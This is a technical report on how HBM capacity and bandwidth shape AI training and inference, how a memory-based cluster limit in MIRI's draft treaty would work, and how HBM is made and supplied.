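More or faster memory can also lower the compute minimum by raising utilisation, because an accelerator that waits less for data spends more of its time on arithmetic. But Meta and DeepSeek already reached about 40% utilisation on accelerators with 80 GB, so perfect utilisation would cut the number of chips by at most a factor of 2.5. Memory is also only one of several things that keep utilisation down.

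### Capacity and the cost of splitting a model

Developers with too little HBM per accelerator have to recompute more activations and split the model more finely. The finer split adds communication between accelerators and gives each one smaller matrices to work on, which uses the logic die less efficiently.

The MLPerf industry benchmark includes a training test based on GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters. NVIDIA needed 256 H100s to reach the best speed per accelerator in this test, but only 64 Blackwells. Under the 16-byte rule, 44 H100s or 20 B200s could hold the training state, so efficient training required several times as many chips as the memory minimum. The extra memory on each Blackwell let a smaller cluster run efficiently, but since each Blackwell was only twice as fast as an H100, the 64 Blackwells were about half as fast as the 256 H100s.

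In a later round, all of Llama 2 70B fit on one Blackwell GPU during fine-tuning, so NVIDIA no longer had to split the model. Eight Blackwells finished 2.5 times as fast as eight H100s. Their peak 16-bit speed is also about 2.5 times as high, so the larger memory probably helped keep utilisation steady rather than raising it. In training Llama 3.1 405B with 512 accelerators, Blackwells were only 2.2 times as fast as H100s.

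### A simulation of larger memories

In 2025, Tithi and colleagues simulated how HBM capacity affects training speed, because no accelerator is sold in both 80 GB and 1 TB versions. They modelled 512 accelerators training mixture-of-experts models and varied the HBM on each from 80 GB to 1,280 GB, with a final case of unlimited memory. For each capacity, their software searched for the fastest way to divide the model among the accelerators.

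A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the unconfirmed size of GPT-4, trained 4.9 times as fast with unlimited memory as with 80 GB. At 80 GB, the best arrangement split the arithmetic in each layer 16 ways, and communication took 79% of the running time, compared with 1.6% at 640 GB. Increasing memory to 320 GB gave most of the speedup.

The 4.9-fold gain seems to apply to a conventional network, with fast links inside groups of 64 accelerators and slower ones between groups. Tithi and colleagues also simulated an optical network that is equally fast everywhere, where the gain was 3.75-fold. Splitting a model slows training less when the links are faster, so removing the splits gives a smaller gain.

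For a model with 29 trillion parameters, extra memory increased training speed by a factor of only about 1.2 on the optical network. The model needed at least 320 GB per accelerator to run at all, so the comparison starts at a capacity where the smaller model had already gained most of its speedup. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models benefit less from extra memory.

The 4.9-fold figure is a poor guide to real accelerators. Since utilisation can't exceed 100%, the simulated 80 GB chips must have started at about 20% or less, half of what Meta and DeepSeek got from real ones. One reason for the low utilisation is that the simulated chip was much faster than an H100, at 4,600 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so 80 GB gave it only 17 GB per H100-equivalent, compared with 71 GB for Rubin. At Rubin's ratio it would have about 330 GB, roughly where the gains levelled off. The cluster also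 had little spare memory. With 80 GB each, its 512 chips had 41 TB in total, and the training state would take about 36 TB at the 20 bytes per parameter that Tithi and colleagues assume.

The underlying software predicted training times to within 10% in tests on real A100 and H100 clusters. It has not been tested on accelerators with a terabyte of HBM, because none exist yet.

### Operations per byte

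The effect of bandwidth depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives the standard rule:

highest possible speed = the smaller of F and B × I,

where F is the accelerator's peak FLOP/s, B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second and I the arithmetic intensity. The accelerator can reach its peak only if I is at least F ÷ B. For the H100, that is 989 trillion divided by 3.35 trillion, or 295 operations per byte.

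Pretraining, the main stage of training on a large body of text, easily exceeds this. In the forward pass, an accelerator does 2 operations per token with each 2-byte parameter it reads, so intensity rises with the number of tokens it processes together. For a square matrix as wide as Llama 3.1 405B (16,384) and one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the accelerator does about 4,100 operations per byte, counting the bytes for the inputs and outputs. If eight accelerators each take a slice of the matrix, as in Meta's training run, the figure drops to about 1,500, still five times what an H100 needs. Faster memory would therefore do little to speed up these multiplications, which make up most of the work.

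Some smaller steps, such as rescaling the values between layers, do few operations per byte and depend on bandwidth even in pretraining. Tithi and colleagues simulated 8,192 accelerators and found that raising bandwidth from 3 to 48 TB/s made a 1.8-trillion-parameter model train up to 4.5 times as fast, and a dense 175-billion-parameter model 2.6 times as fast. But their simulated chip was so fast that at 3 TB/s it would need about 1,500 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak, more than any accelerator on the market needs.

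Generating text is very different, because a model generates one token at a time. When an accelerator works on a single answer, it does only two operations with each two-byte parameter it reads from HBM. That is one operation per byte, which limits an H100 to 0.3% of its peak computing speed. Software therefore generates many answers at once, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them.

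| Accelerator | Operations per byte needed for peak speed | Highest share of peak, 1 answer | Highest share of peak, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB | 156 | 0.6% | 41% |
| H100 | 295 | 0.3% | 22% |
| H200 | 206 | 0.5% | 31% |
| B200 | 281–313 | 0.3–0.4% | 20–23% |

The table uses dense 16-bit speeds and counts only parameter reads. From the A100 to the H100, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose by a factor of 3.2 but bandwidth by only about 1.7, so text generation sped up less than arithmetic did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that an H100 generates text about 1.7 times as fast as an A100, in line with the increase in bandwidth.

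Each answer also needs its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far, which the accelerator rereads for each new token. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a cache size of 42.9 GB for 128,000 tokens, compared with 140 GB for the parameters. Generating more answers at once doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per answer, because answers don't share caches.

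Capacity therefore limits how many answers an accelerator can work on at once, and bandwidth limits how fast it can extend them. If eight H100s hold this 70-billion-parameter model and use all their remaining memory for caches, they have room for about 47 answers of 32,000 tokens each. Eight H200s have room for about 92, nearly twice as many with only 76% more memory, because the parameters take up the same space in both. Reading all this memory once takes 24 milliseconds on the H100s and 29 on the H200s, and each pass adds one token to every answer. The H200s could thus generate up to 1.6 times as many tokens per second, compared with 1.4 times from their higher bandwidth alone.

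### What the H200 gained from its memory

The H200 is the closest thing to a natural experiment, since Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed and changed the memory.

| Test | H200's gain in speed over the H100 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, Llama 3 8B | 13% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B | 14–16% |
| Training a graph neural network | 47% |
| Generating text, Llama 3 8B | 10% |
| Generating text, Llama 2 70B, equal power | up to 28% |
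| Generating text, Llama 2 70B, H200 at 1,000 watts | 43–45% |

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from a university computing centre in Erlangen, Germany, reports that Llama 3 8B pretraining ran at 30,271 tokens per second on each H100 and 34,107 on each H200, a 13% gain. The H100s were an unusual version with 94 GB of HBM and 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, so the H200s had 50% more memory and twice the bandwidth. If the same 13% gain applied to Llama 3.1 405B, finishing training in 60 days would take about 16,400 H200s instead of 18,478 H100s. That reduction is small compared with the fourfold drop from Rubin's faster arithmetic, and it is uncertain because the tests used a model a fiftieth of the size on a single server.

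NVIDIA reported the other results itself. The 14% gain in fine-tuning and the 47% gain for graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items, came from one round of MLPerf. In a later round, the fine-tuning gain was about 16%. The fine-tuning tests used LoRA, which trains only a small number of extra parameters, so their results are weak evidence about full training.

Generation gained less than pretraining in the Erlangen tests, which is odd because generation usually depends much more on bandwidth. The model was small and the centre used the largest batches that ran reliably, so the H100s may already have been working on enough answers at once to keep their logic dies fairly busy. NVIDIA describes something similar for Llama 2 70B. With the H200's memory, NVIDIA's software no longer had to split the model, and arithmetic became the limit on generation speed, so more bandwidth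 would have made little difference.

Power also affects the comparison. When the Erlangen centre capped both accelerators at 400 watts, the H100 was faster at both tasks, by about 12% in pretraining.

### Why reinforcement learning needs more from memory

Reinforcement learning makes generation speed much more important to training, because the model must write a large set of answers in every step. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took 84% of the time for a code model and 91% for a maths model, where the models had 32 billion parameters and answers were limited to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95% of the time.

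The share is lower when answers are shorter. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured 49% on ordinary requests and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72%. For one 30-billion-parameter model, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 23% in a short early stage and 87% in a later stage with much longer answers.

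Developers often run generation and parameter updates on separate accelerators, and the division shows how much hardware each needs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using 20 servers for generation and 8 for updates with a 32-billion-parameter model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a ratio of 3.9 to 5.4 generating accelerators per updating accelerator. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), however, reports an even split of 512 H200s for a model that operates computers through screenshots.

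Beam's developers pretrained it on 6,144 B300-generation accelerators for 21.9 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 for about four weeks. If all the accelerators ran throughout both stages, reinforcement learning took about 2.2 times as many accelerator-days as pretraining, and generation alone took more than half the total for the two stages. A compute minimum based only on pretraining would therefore greatly underestimate the computing power Beam needed.

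Utilisation is also lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. For a cost estimate, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. These figures are not measurements, but if they are right, the same number of operations would take roughly twice as many chips in reinforcement learning.

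The caches for long answers also fill up HBM. If they outgrow it, the software usually drops some unfinished answers from the batch and recomputes their caches later, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains. *RL in the Wild* (2025) found that this happened often during training on programming tasks with 16 GPUs. Developers can avoid this by using smaller batches, but then the logic dies do less work each time they read the parameters.

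They can also spread the parameters over more accelerators, which leaves more memory on each for caches. *RollPacker* (2025) describes trying this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Running each copy of the model on two GPUs instead of one shortened generation by 25% in rounds with many short answers. In rounds with a few very long answers, the extra communication cancelled out the benefit.

Those long answers leave GPUs idle, and more memory capacity can't solve that. He et al. found that the first GPU to finish its answers sat idle for about 76% of the generation time while others completed theirs. Higher bandwidth would help, because it shortens the time to generate each token.

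Software can make up for some of the missing bandwidth. In speculative decoding, a method that takes little compute predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them all in one pass, so the model reads its parameters less often. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* reports that this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and whole training steps about 1.4 times as fast.

The speed of text generation can depend heavily on memory, as two Nvidia accelerators show. The H20 has 15% of the H800's 16-bit speed, but slightly more HBM (96 GB) and more bandwidth (4 TB/s). *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured cost per token on both chips for models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Those costs and the paper's rental prices imply that an H20 generated text about 95% as fast as an H800, but updated parameters only 11% as fast.

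The H20 does worse when a model acts as an agent, taking many short turns and rereading a growing history each time. The model processes all the tokens it reads together, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared six H20s with two H800s, at about the same total cost. The H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s on a maths task with long answers, but up to about 1.9 times as long on a game with many turns.

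A count in H100-equivalents would not capture this difference. Ten thousand H20s equal only about 1,500 H100-equivalents, but at the speeds Yan and colleagues measured, they could generate about as much text for reinforcement learning as 9,500 H100s.

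## A treaty limit stated in gigabytes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) originally would have required governments to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and the draft now covers any cluster that exceeds either limit. MIRI explained the change in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) and published a fuller report, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a month later. According to that report, every earlier threshold for reporting clusters, proposed or enacted, used computing power alone.

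### The original limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Under the treaty, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task. Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit and bring them into declared facilities. It would also have to list the location, type and number of the chips, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

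The number 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which the treaty starts to require approval for a training run, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where the ban begins. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, reaching 10<sup>24</sup> would take five years.

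A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of 10,000 chips would be relatively easy to find and that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, so a limit of 16 is already ambitious. They still leave open lowering it to 8 later. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report only clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed.

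### Why MIRI added memory

Under the original rule, a government could leave either 16 H100s or 16 H200s unregistered, even though the H100s have 1,280 GB of HBM in total and the H200s have 2,256 GB.

MIRI was concerned about distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model over long-distance links. The treaty had always prohibited small unregistered sites from doing this, because chips that share a task count as one cluster. But an inspector who found only one site might see nothing illegal. A memory limit restricts the size of the model each site can hold, whatever its computing power.

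MIRI first estimated that the change would nearly double the cost of evading the treaty and require five times as many sites, though the fuller report put the added cost at about 50%. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests only that a memory limit might be enough. If it wasn't, governments could lower the size limit for all unmonitored clusters, but that would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

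### How many chips fit under each limit

The table shows how many chips each limit would allow, based on advertised memory and 16-bit speeds. Google advertises the TPU v6e's memory as 32 GB, which is about 34 GB in decimal units.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip (GB) | Within 16 H100-equivalents | Within 1,280 GB | Within both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 32 | 17 | 40 | 17 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
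| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Nvidia B300, AMD MI355X | 288 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The new memory limit matters only for accelerators with more than 80 GB per H100-equivalent, which reach it before the compute limit. It therefore makes a large difference for the H200 and MI300X but none for Rubin, because four Rubins slightly exceed the compute limit of 16 H100-equivalents with only 1,152 GB of memory.

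Nvidia and AMD sell many of their accelerators in servers of eight, so whether a whole server fits often matters more. Two H100 servers come exactly to the limit and stay outside the treaty. The memory limit reduces the allowance for H200s from two servers to one, and for MI300Xs from one to none, since eight MI300Xs have 1,536 GB. Servers with eight B200s or B300s already exceeded the compute limit.

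As accelerators gain memory, fewer fit within a fixed number of gigabytes. The limit allows sixteen accelerators with 80 GB, four with 288 GB, and only two of AMD's 432 GB MI455X. If Nvidia releases Rubin Ultra with the terabyte it announced, only one would fit. If memory per accelerator keeps growing 38% a year, as it did from the H100 to Rubin, a single accelerator would exceed the 1,280 GB limit in about 2031. The memory shortage could delay this, given that Nvidia has reportedly tested versions of Rubin Ultra with 256 GB or less.

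A limit on total memory still fits MIRI's aim of restricting the size of model an unmonitored site can hold, because that size depends on the site's total memory, however many chips it is spread over. If the treaty had fixed the number of chips at 16, the memory allowed at a site would have grown 3.6-fold between the H100 and Rubin. The compute limit also allows fewer chips as they get faster. For Nvidia's main accelerators, the number allowed has fallen from 16 H100s to three Rubins.

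The compute limit is also ambiguous, because Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent both by 16-bit speed and by a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. A Rubin chip counts as about 4 H100-equivalents by the first definition but nearly 9 by the second if the score uses 8-bit numbers, so the treaty would allow either three unregistered Rubins or one, depending on the definition.

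### The largest model that fits in 1,280 GB

If 80% of the memory is usable, as Xu and colleagues assume, a cluster at the limit has 1,024 GB for the training state. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for a 64-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 405B is more than six times as large, and Kimi K3 is more than 40 times as large.

MIRI's fuller report gives a higher figure of about 91 billion parameters, which implies about 14 bytes per parameter with no memory reserved. Using 12 bytes per parameter and the 80% rule gives 85 billion. None of these figures accounts for the memory needed for activations, which would reduce the maximum model size further.

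A dense model with 64 billion parameters would reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per training run after about 2.6 trillion tokens, a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The memory limit therefore still allows a model about as large as a developer might choose for the largest permitted run. It mainly rules out much larger models, including large mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic they do.

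The limit also doesn't cover ordinary server memory. Horizon-LM and similar systems keep the training state there, so a small amount of accelerator memory no longer sets a firm maximum on model size. Training this way is slower, and the compute limit still applies. But a developer who relied on server memory could train a model with more than 64 billion parameters without exceeding 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, so MIRI's estimate of the cost of evasion could be too high.

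### Which memory counts

MIRI's announcement describes the new limit as 1,280 GB of "high-bandwidth memory", but the treaty text uses "accelerator memory". Graphics cards use GDDR, which is accelerator memory but not HBM. If GDDR counts, a company that renders films on 54 cards with 24 GB each would have 1,296 GB and would have to register. If only HBM counts, the company could have any number of these cards without reaching the memory limit.

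Counting only HBM would make the rule easier to apply, but it would leave a gap for accelerators built with other memory. A developer can train on GDDR cards, although much more slowly, and Huawei now designs its own memory for its Ascend accelerators, so lawyers could dispute whether a particular product is HBM. The broader phrase avoids that dispute but leaves unclear whether to count memory that an accelerator shares with a conventional processor. Nvidia's GH200 module has 96 GB of HBM and 480 GB of LPDDR, which its accelerator can also reach over a fast link. The limit would allow 13 of these modules if only the HBM counts, but two if all the memory does.

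The treaty would also have to specify whether the limit applies to a chip's advertised memory or the amount physically installed. Nine H200s have 1,269 GB at the advertised 141 GB each, which is under the limit, but 1,296 GB at the 144 GB their stacks should hold, which is over it.

Other parts of the text still describe the old rule. Article II now covers clusters with computing capacity "or accelerator memory" above 16 H100-equivalents, though it defines the H100-equivalent purely as a unit of computing power. A later sentence in the same definition resolves this by giving the memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 GB. Article V, which contains the duty to register, still describes covered clusters as those with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and lets governments leave chips below that capacity undeclared. A government with ten H200s could cite Article V to justify not registering them. Scher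 and colleagues present the text as an illustration for negotiators to revise, and these mistakes would be easy to fix. Deciding which kinds of memory to include would be harder, because each choice affects different users.

### Desktop computers with large shared memory

Some desktop computers now have more memory available for AI than six H100 accelerators. The largest Mac Studio that Apple (2026) announced in August has 512 GB, shared by its conventional and graphics processors. Three of them together have 1,536 GB, more than the treaty would allow. Apple advertises clusters of four for running large models. It also describes the memory as "high-bandwidth unified memory", so even a limit on high-bandwidth memory would need a technical definition of HBM to exclude these computers.

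In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) tested a stack of four earlier Macs that Apple had lent for the test. The four cost just under $40,000, less than a tenth of the price of 16 H100s. The links between them carried about 50 to 60 gigabits per second, more than twice the treaty's threshold, and the stack ran a version of Kimi K2 at around 30 tokens a second. Under a broad reading of accelerator memory, an enthusiast could exceed the limit with equipment that fits on a desk. Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid this when they chose 16 H100s.

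Few people are likely to own such a stack for now. MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026) gives an expected starting price well above $10,000 for the new 512 GB model, and Apple stopped selling the previous one in March because of the memory shortage. The competing Nvidia and AMD desktops that Geerling mentions have 128 GB each, so exceeding the limit would take eleven of them.

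Whether a Mac counts depends on the treaty's definition of an AI chip. Scher and colleagues include hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it for AI, and they leave a more precise definition to an annex. The treaty could count only memory above a certain speed relative to its size. The new Mac Studio moves 1.2 TB/s, so it takes about 0.43 seconds to read all its memory once, while an H100 takes 0.024 seconds. Alternatively, the memory limit could apply only to clusters with at least a few H100-equivalents of computing power. Either change would exclude most desktops but would make the rule more complicated.

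### The burden on other users

MIRI argues in its fuller report that the memory limit places a minimal burden on ordinary users. It lists examples it considers well below the limit, including research workstations with four to eight GPUs, servers with 640 GB of memory, rented machines that run finished models, and rendering farms that use GDDR. The list doesn't include desktops with shared memory. The rendering farm example holds only if the treaty counts HBM alone, which its current wording does not do.

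The figure of 640 GB describes an H100 server, and newer servers have much more memory. One with eight B200s has 1,440 GB, but the compute limit already covers it, and the memory limit adds no further duty. According to the same passage in the report, only clusters with 4,000 GB or more, "usually 17 or more" chips, would need registering. Seventeen H100s have 1,360 GB, so the 4,000 is probably a mistake.

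The extra burden falls mainly on owners of a few accelerators with a lot of memory. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a system that humanities researchers in Austria use. Its main site, in Graz, has twelve H200s and some smaller cards. The H200s come to at most 12 H100-equivalents but have 1,692 GB of HBM, so they would fall under the treaty only because of the memory limit. The second site, in Krems, has six H200s with 846 GB and would stay below both limits if inspectors treated it as a separate cluster.

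People who run large open models on their own hardware could also exceed the limit. Xu and colleagues calculate that thirteen H100s can hold the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, so running that model wouldn't require registration. Kimi K3 would take at least 1.4 TB even at 4 bits per parameter. Keeping the whole model in accelerator memory would require a registered cluster, although the treaty isn't meant to prevent people from running finished models.

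Scher and colleagues respond that a small cluster might have to move to a larger, monitored data centre, but its owner could still use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. That would probably suit the Austrian researchers, who already share their machines between sites, but it would work poorly for someone who bought a desktop machine to keep their data at home.

### When to revise the number

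Progress in training methods would be a reason to lower both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arithmetic needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They argue that the size of cluster inspectors need to monitor would fall at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Their treaty would ban most research into such methods, partly to keep the limits useful for longer. Methods that reduce the bytes per parameter affect the memory limit more directly. Cutting 16 bytes to 12 would fit a third more parameters in the same 1,280 GB, so keeping the maximum at 64 billion parameters would mean lowering the limit to 960 GB.

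If desktops with large memories became common, that would be a reason to raise the memory limit or exempt them. A cut to 8 H100-equivalents would lower the limit to 640 GB if it applied to memory too. A single H200 server or two of the largest Mac Studios would then exceed it.

Under the treaty, a technical body would propose changes to the definitions. Its director could immediately change the size threshold for covered clusters if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto a change. The treaty sets no timetable for reviewing the threshold. Because each country could block a revision that hurt its own industry, negotiators might do better to agree in advance on what would trigger one, such as a fall in the bytes per parameter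 that developers typically use.

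## Who makes HBM, how it is made and how much there is

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's HBM. They sold about $35 billion of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip components. About 90% went into accelerators designed by the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In October 2026, SK Hynix said its customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply.

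### From a silicon wafer to an accelerator

HBM starts out much like ordinary DRAM. Patel and colleagues describe the additional steps that turn it into stacks.

1. The maker builds memory circuits on a silicon wafer 300 mm across, which has room for several hundred dies.
2. Machines etch narrow holes into the wafer and fill them with metal. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and data between layers.
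3. The maker adds tiny solder bumps to the front of the wafer, attaches it to a temporary carrier, grinds down the back until the TSVs show through, and adds bumps there too. Dies for the top of a stack need no TSVs, and bumps on one side only.
4. The maker cuts the wafers into dies, and a bonding machine stacks them on a base die. The TSVs are about 40 micrometres apart, so the machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres.
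5. The maker tests the finished stack for faults, speed and power use.
6. A packaging company, usually TSMC, mounts the stacks and the logic dies side by side on an interposer. TSMC calls its process CoWoS.

An ordinary DRAM line lacks the machines to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), so the industry measures HBM capacity by the number of wafers a company can process on these machines. A company that adds them can convert DRAM capacity to HBM and later convert it back.

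The three makers use two methods to bond the layers. SK Hynix melts all the solder joints in a stack at once and fills the gaps with moulding compound in one step. Samsung and Micron put a film between the layers and press and heat each layer in turn, which takes longer and makes it harder for the stack to shed heat.

Few companies make the bonding machines. The South Korean firm Hanmi supplied all of SK Hynix's until late 2024, when SK Hynix placed a large order with a rival, Hanwha. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's plants. Patel and colleagues judged that without them SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its most important products within months, if not weeks. SK Hynix then placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back.

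### Where each step happens

| Step | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wafers | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Taiwan and Japan |
| HBM4 base die | TSMC, Taiwan | Own foundry, South Korea | Own process |
| Stacking and testing | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | South Chungcheong province, South Korea | Mainly Taiwan |
| Mounting beside the logic die | Mostly TSMC, Taiwan | Mostly TSMC, Taiwan | Mostly TSMC, Taiwan |

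SK Hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E but switched to TSMC's advanced logic process for HBM4, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. Its HBM4 base dies therefore travel from Taiwan to South Korea, and most return to Taiwan inside finished stacks. Samsung, which also runs a foundry business, makes HBM4 base dies on its own 4-nanometre process. The securities analyst Son In-jun expects SK Hynix to buy later base dies from Intel as well as TSMC, though SK Hynix says it has not decided.

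CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. If the packaging fails, the memory and logic already attached go to waste. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages survive the older version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer survive the version that Blackwell uses.

Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

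### Why taller stacks fail more often

Every bond in a stack has to work, so if each layer has a success rate of p, a share p<sup>n</sup> of stacks with n layers will be good.

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Patel and colleagues print 87% for 12 layers at a 99% success rate, but their own formula gives 89%.

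One bad bond can waste every layer in the stack, so shorter stacks also yield more usable memory from the same wafers. If each layer bonds successfully 98% of the time, 1,200 memory dies would make about 78 good 12-layer stacks or 128 good 8-layer stacks. The 8-layer stacks would contain about 8% more working memory in total, or 4% more at a 99% success rate.

Patel and colleagues think the earlier work on the wafers is a bigger source of losses than stacking. The TSVs have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack, especially when the memory refreshes its contents. For HBM3E, SK Hynix increased the number of TSVs almost sixfold by spreading power connections around the whole die, which reduced one of the voltage losses by up to 75%.

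HBM makers don't publish their yields. In October 2026, SK Hynix said only that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026).

### The three makers

SK Hynix has led the market throughout the AI boom, but Samsung is catching up quickly.

| Share of the HBM market | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
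| Revenue, second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% | about 21% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Shipments, 2026 (forecast) | 47% | 32% | 20% |
| Shipments, 2027 (forecast) | 39% | 40% | 21% |

All the figures come from the research firm Counterpoint. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) gives the revenue shares, and 권's report on the 2027 price talks gives the forecasts.

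Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026. It used a newer DRAM process than its rivals, which fits more data into the same area but makes good yields harder to achieve. Its stacks reach 11.7 gigabits per second on each data line, above the 9.375 that Rubin now needs.

SK Hynix was later with HBM4. In June the research firm TrendForce reported that signal-timing problems had delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. In the meantime, SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory. By October it was shipping 12-layer HBM4 on the schedule agreed with its main customers. It expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the fourth quarter, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

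Micron, the smallest of the three, is also increasing HBM4 production and has sold all the HBM it can make in 2026, according to *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026).

Samsung may already have passed SK Hynix in HBM revenue. The investment bank Bernstein estimates third-quarter 2026 HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. It based these estimates on South Korean export statistics, telling the two companies apart by the provinces they ship from.

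Bernstein's growth rates imply that the companies had nearly equal HBM sales in the second quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Counterpoint's market-share estimates for the same quarter put SK Hynix about 50% ahead. Professional estimates of each company's HBM sales can thus differ widely, even though both companies are publicly listed and neither is trying to hide its production.

### How much HBM there is

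Epoch AI estimates that quarterly HBM sales rose from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025. It is more confident in its annual totals, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, which come from Micron's public statements. Nvidia accounted for 69% of the 2025 total, up from 46% in 2024.

Epoch AI also adds up the memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022, covering five chip designers, including Huawei. In March 2026 it estimated the total at 70 million TB/s, with a range of 68 to 75 million. That is about the bandwidth of 21 million H100s, and the total was growing roughly fourfold a year. Some of the chips may never have been used.

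An inspector would need these figures in stacks or gigabytes, and both sets can be roughly converted. TrendForce puts the average HBM price in 2026 at about $14 per gigabyte, and Yuan and colleagues use about $20. At those prices, $35 billion would buy 1.8 to 2.5 billion GB, enough for 6 to 9 million B300s. At 24 to 36 GB per stack, that much memory is 50 to 100 million stacks.

The estimate based on total bandwidth is lower. If that total grew about fourfold in the last year, the chips shipped in that time account for about 53 million TB/s. An H100 has 24 GB of memory per TB/s of bandwidth and a B300 has 36 GB, so those chips held about 1.3 to 1.9 billion GB.

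Part of the difference is real, because the sales figure includes HBM for other products, stacks lost in packaging and stacks not yet attached to a logic die. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of unattached HBM in January 2026. The rest of the difference comes from uncertainty about prices and the mix of chips. Public data can therefore give the annual supply of HBM only to within a factor of about two.

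HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. The 63% figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if all the cost estimates are off in the least favourable directions. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

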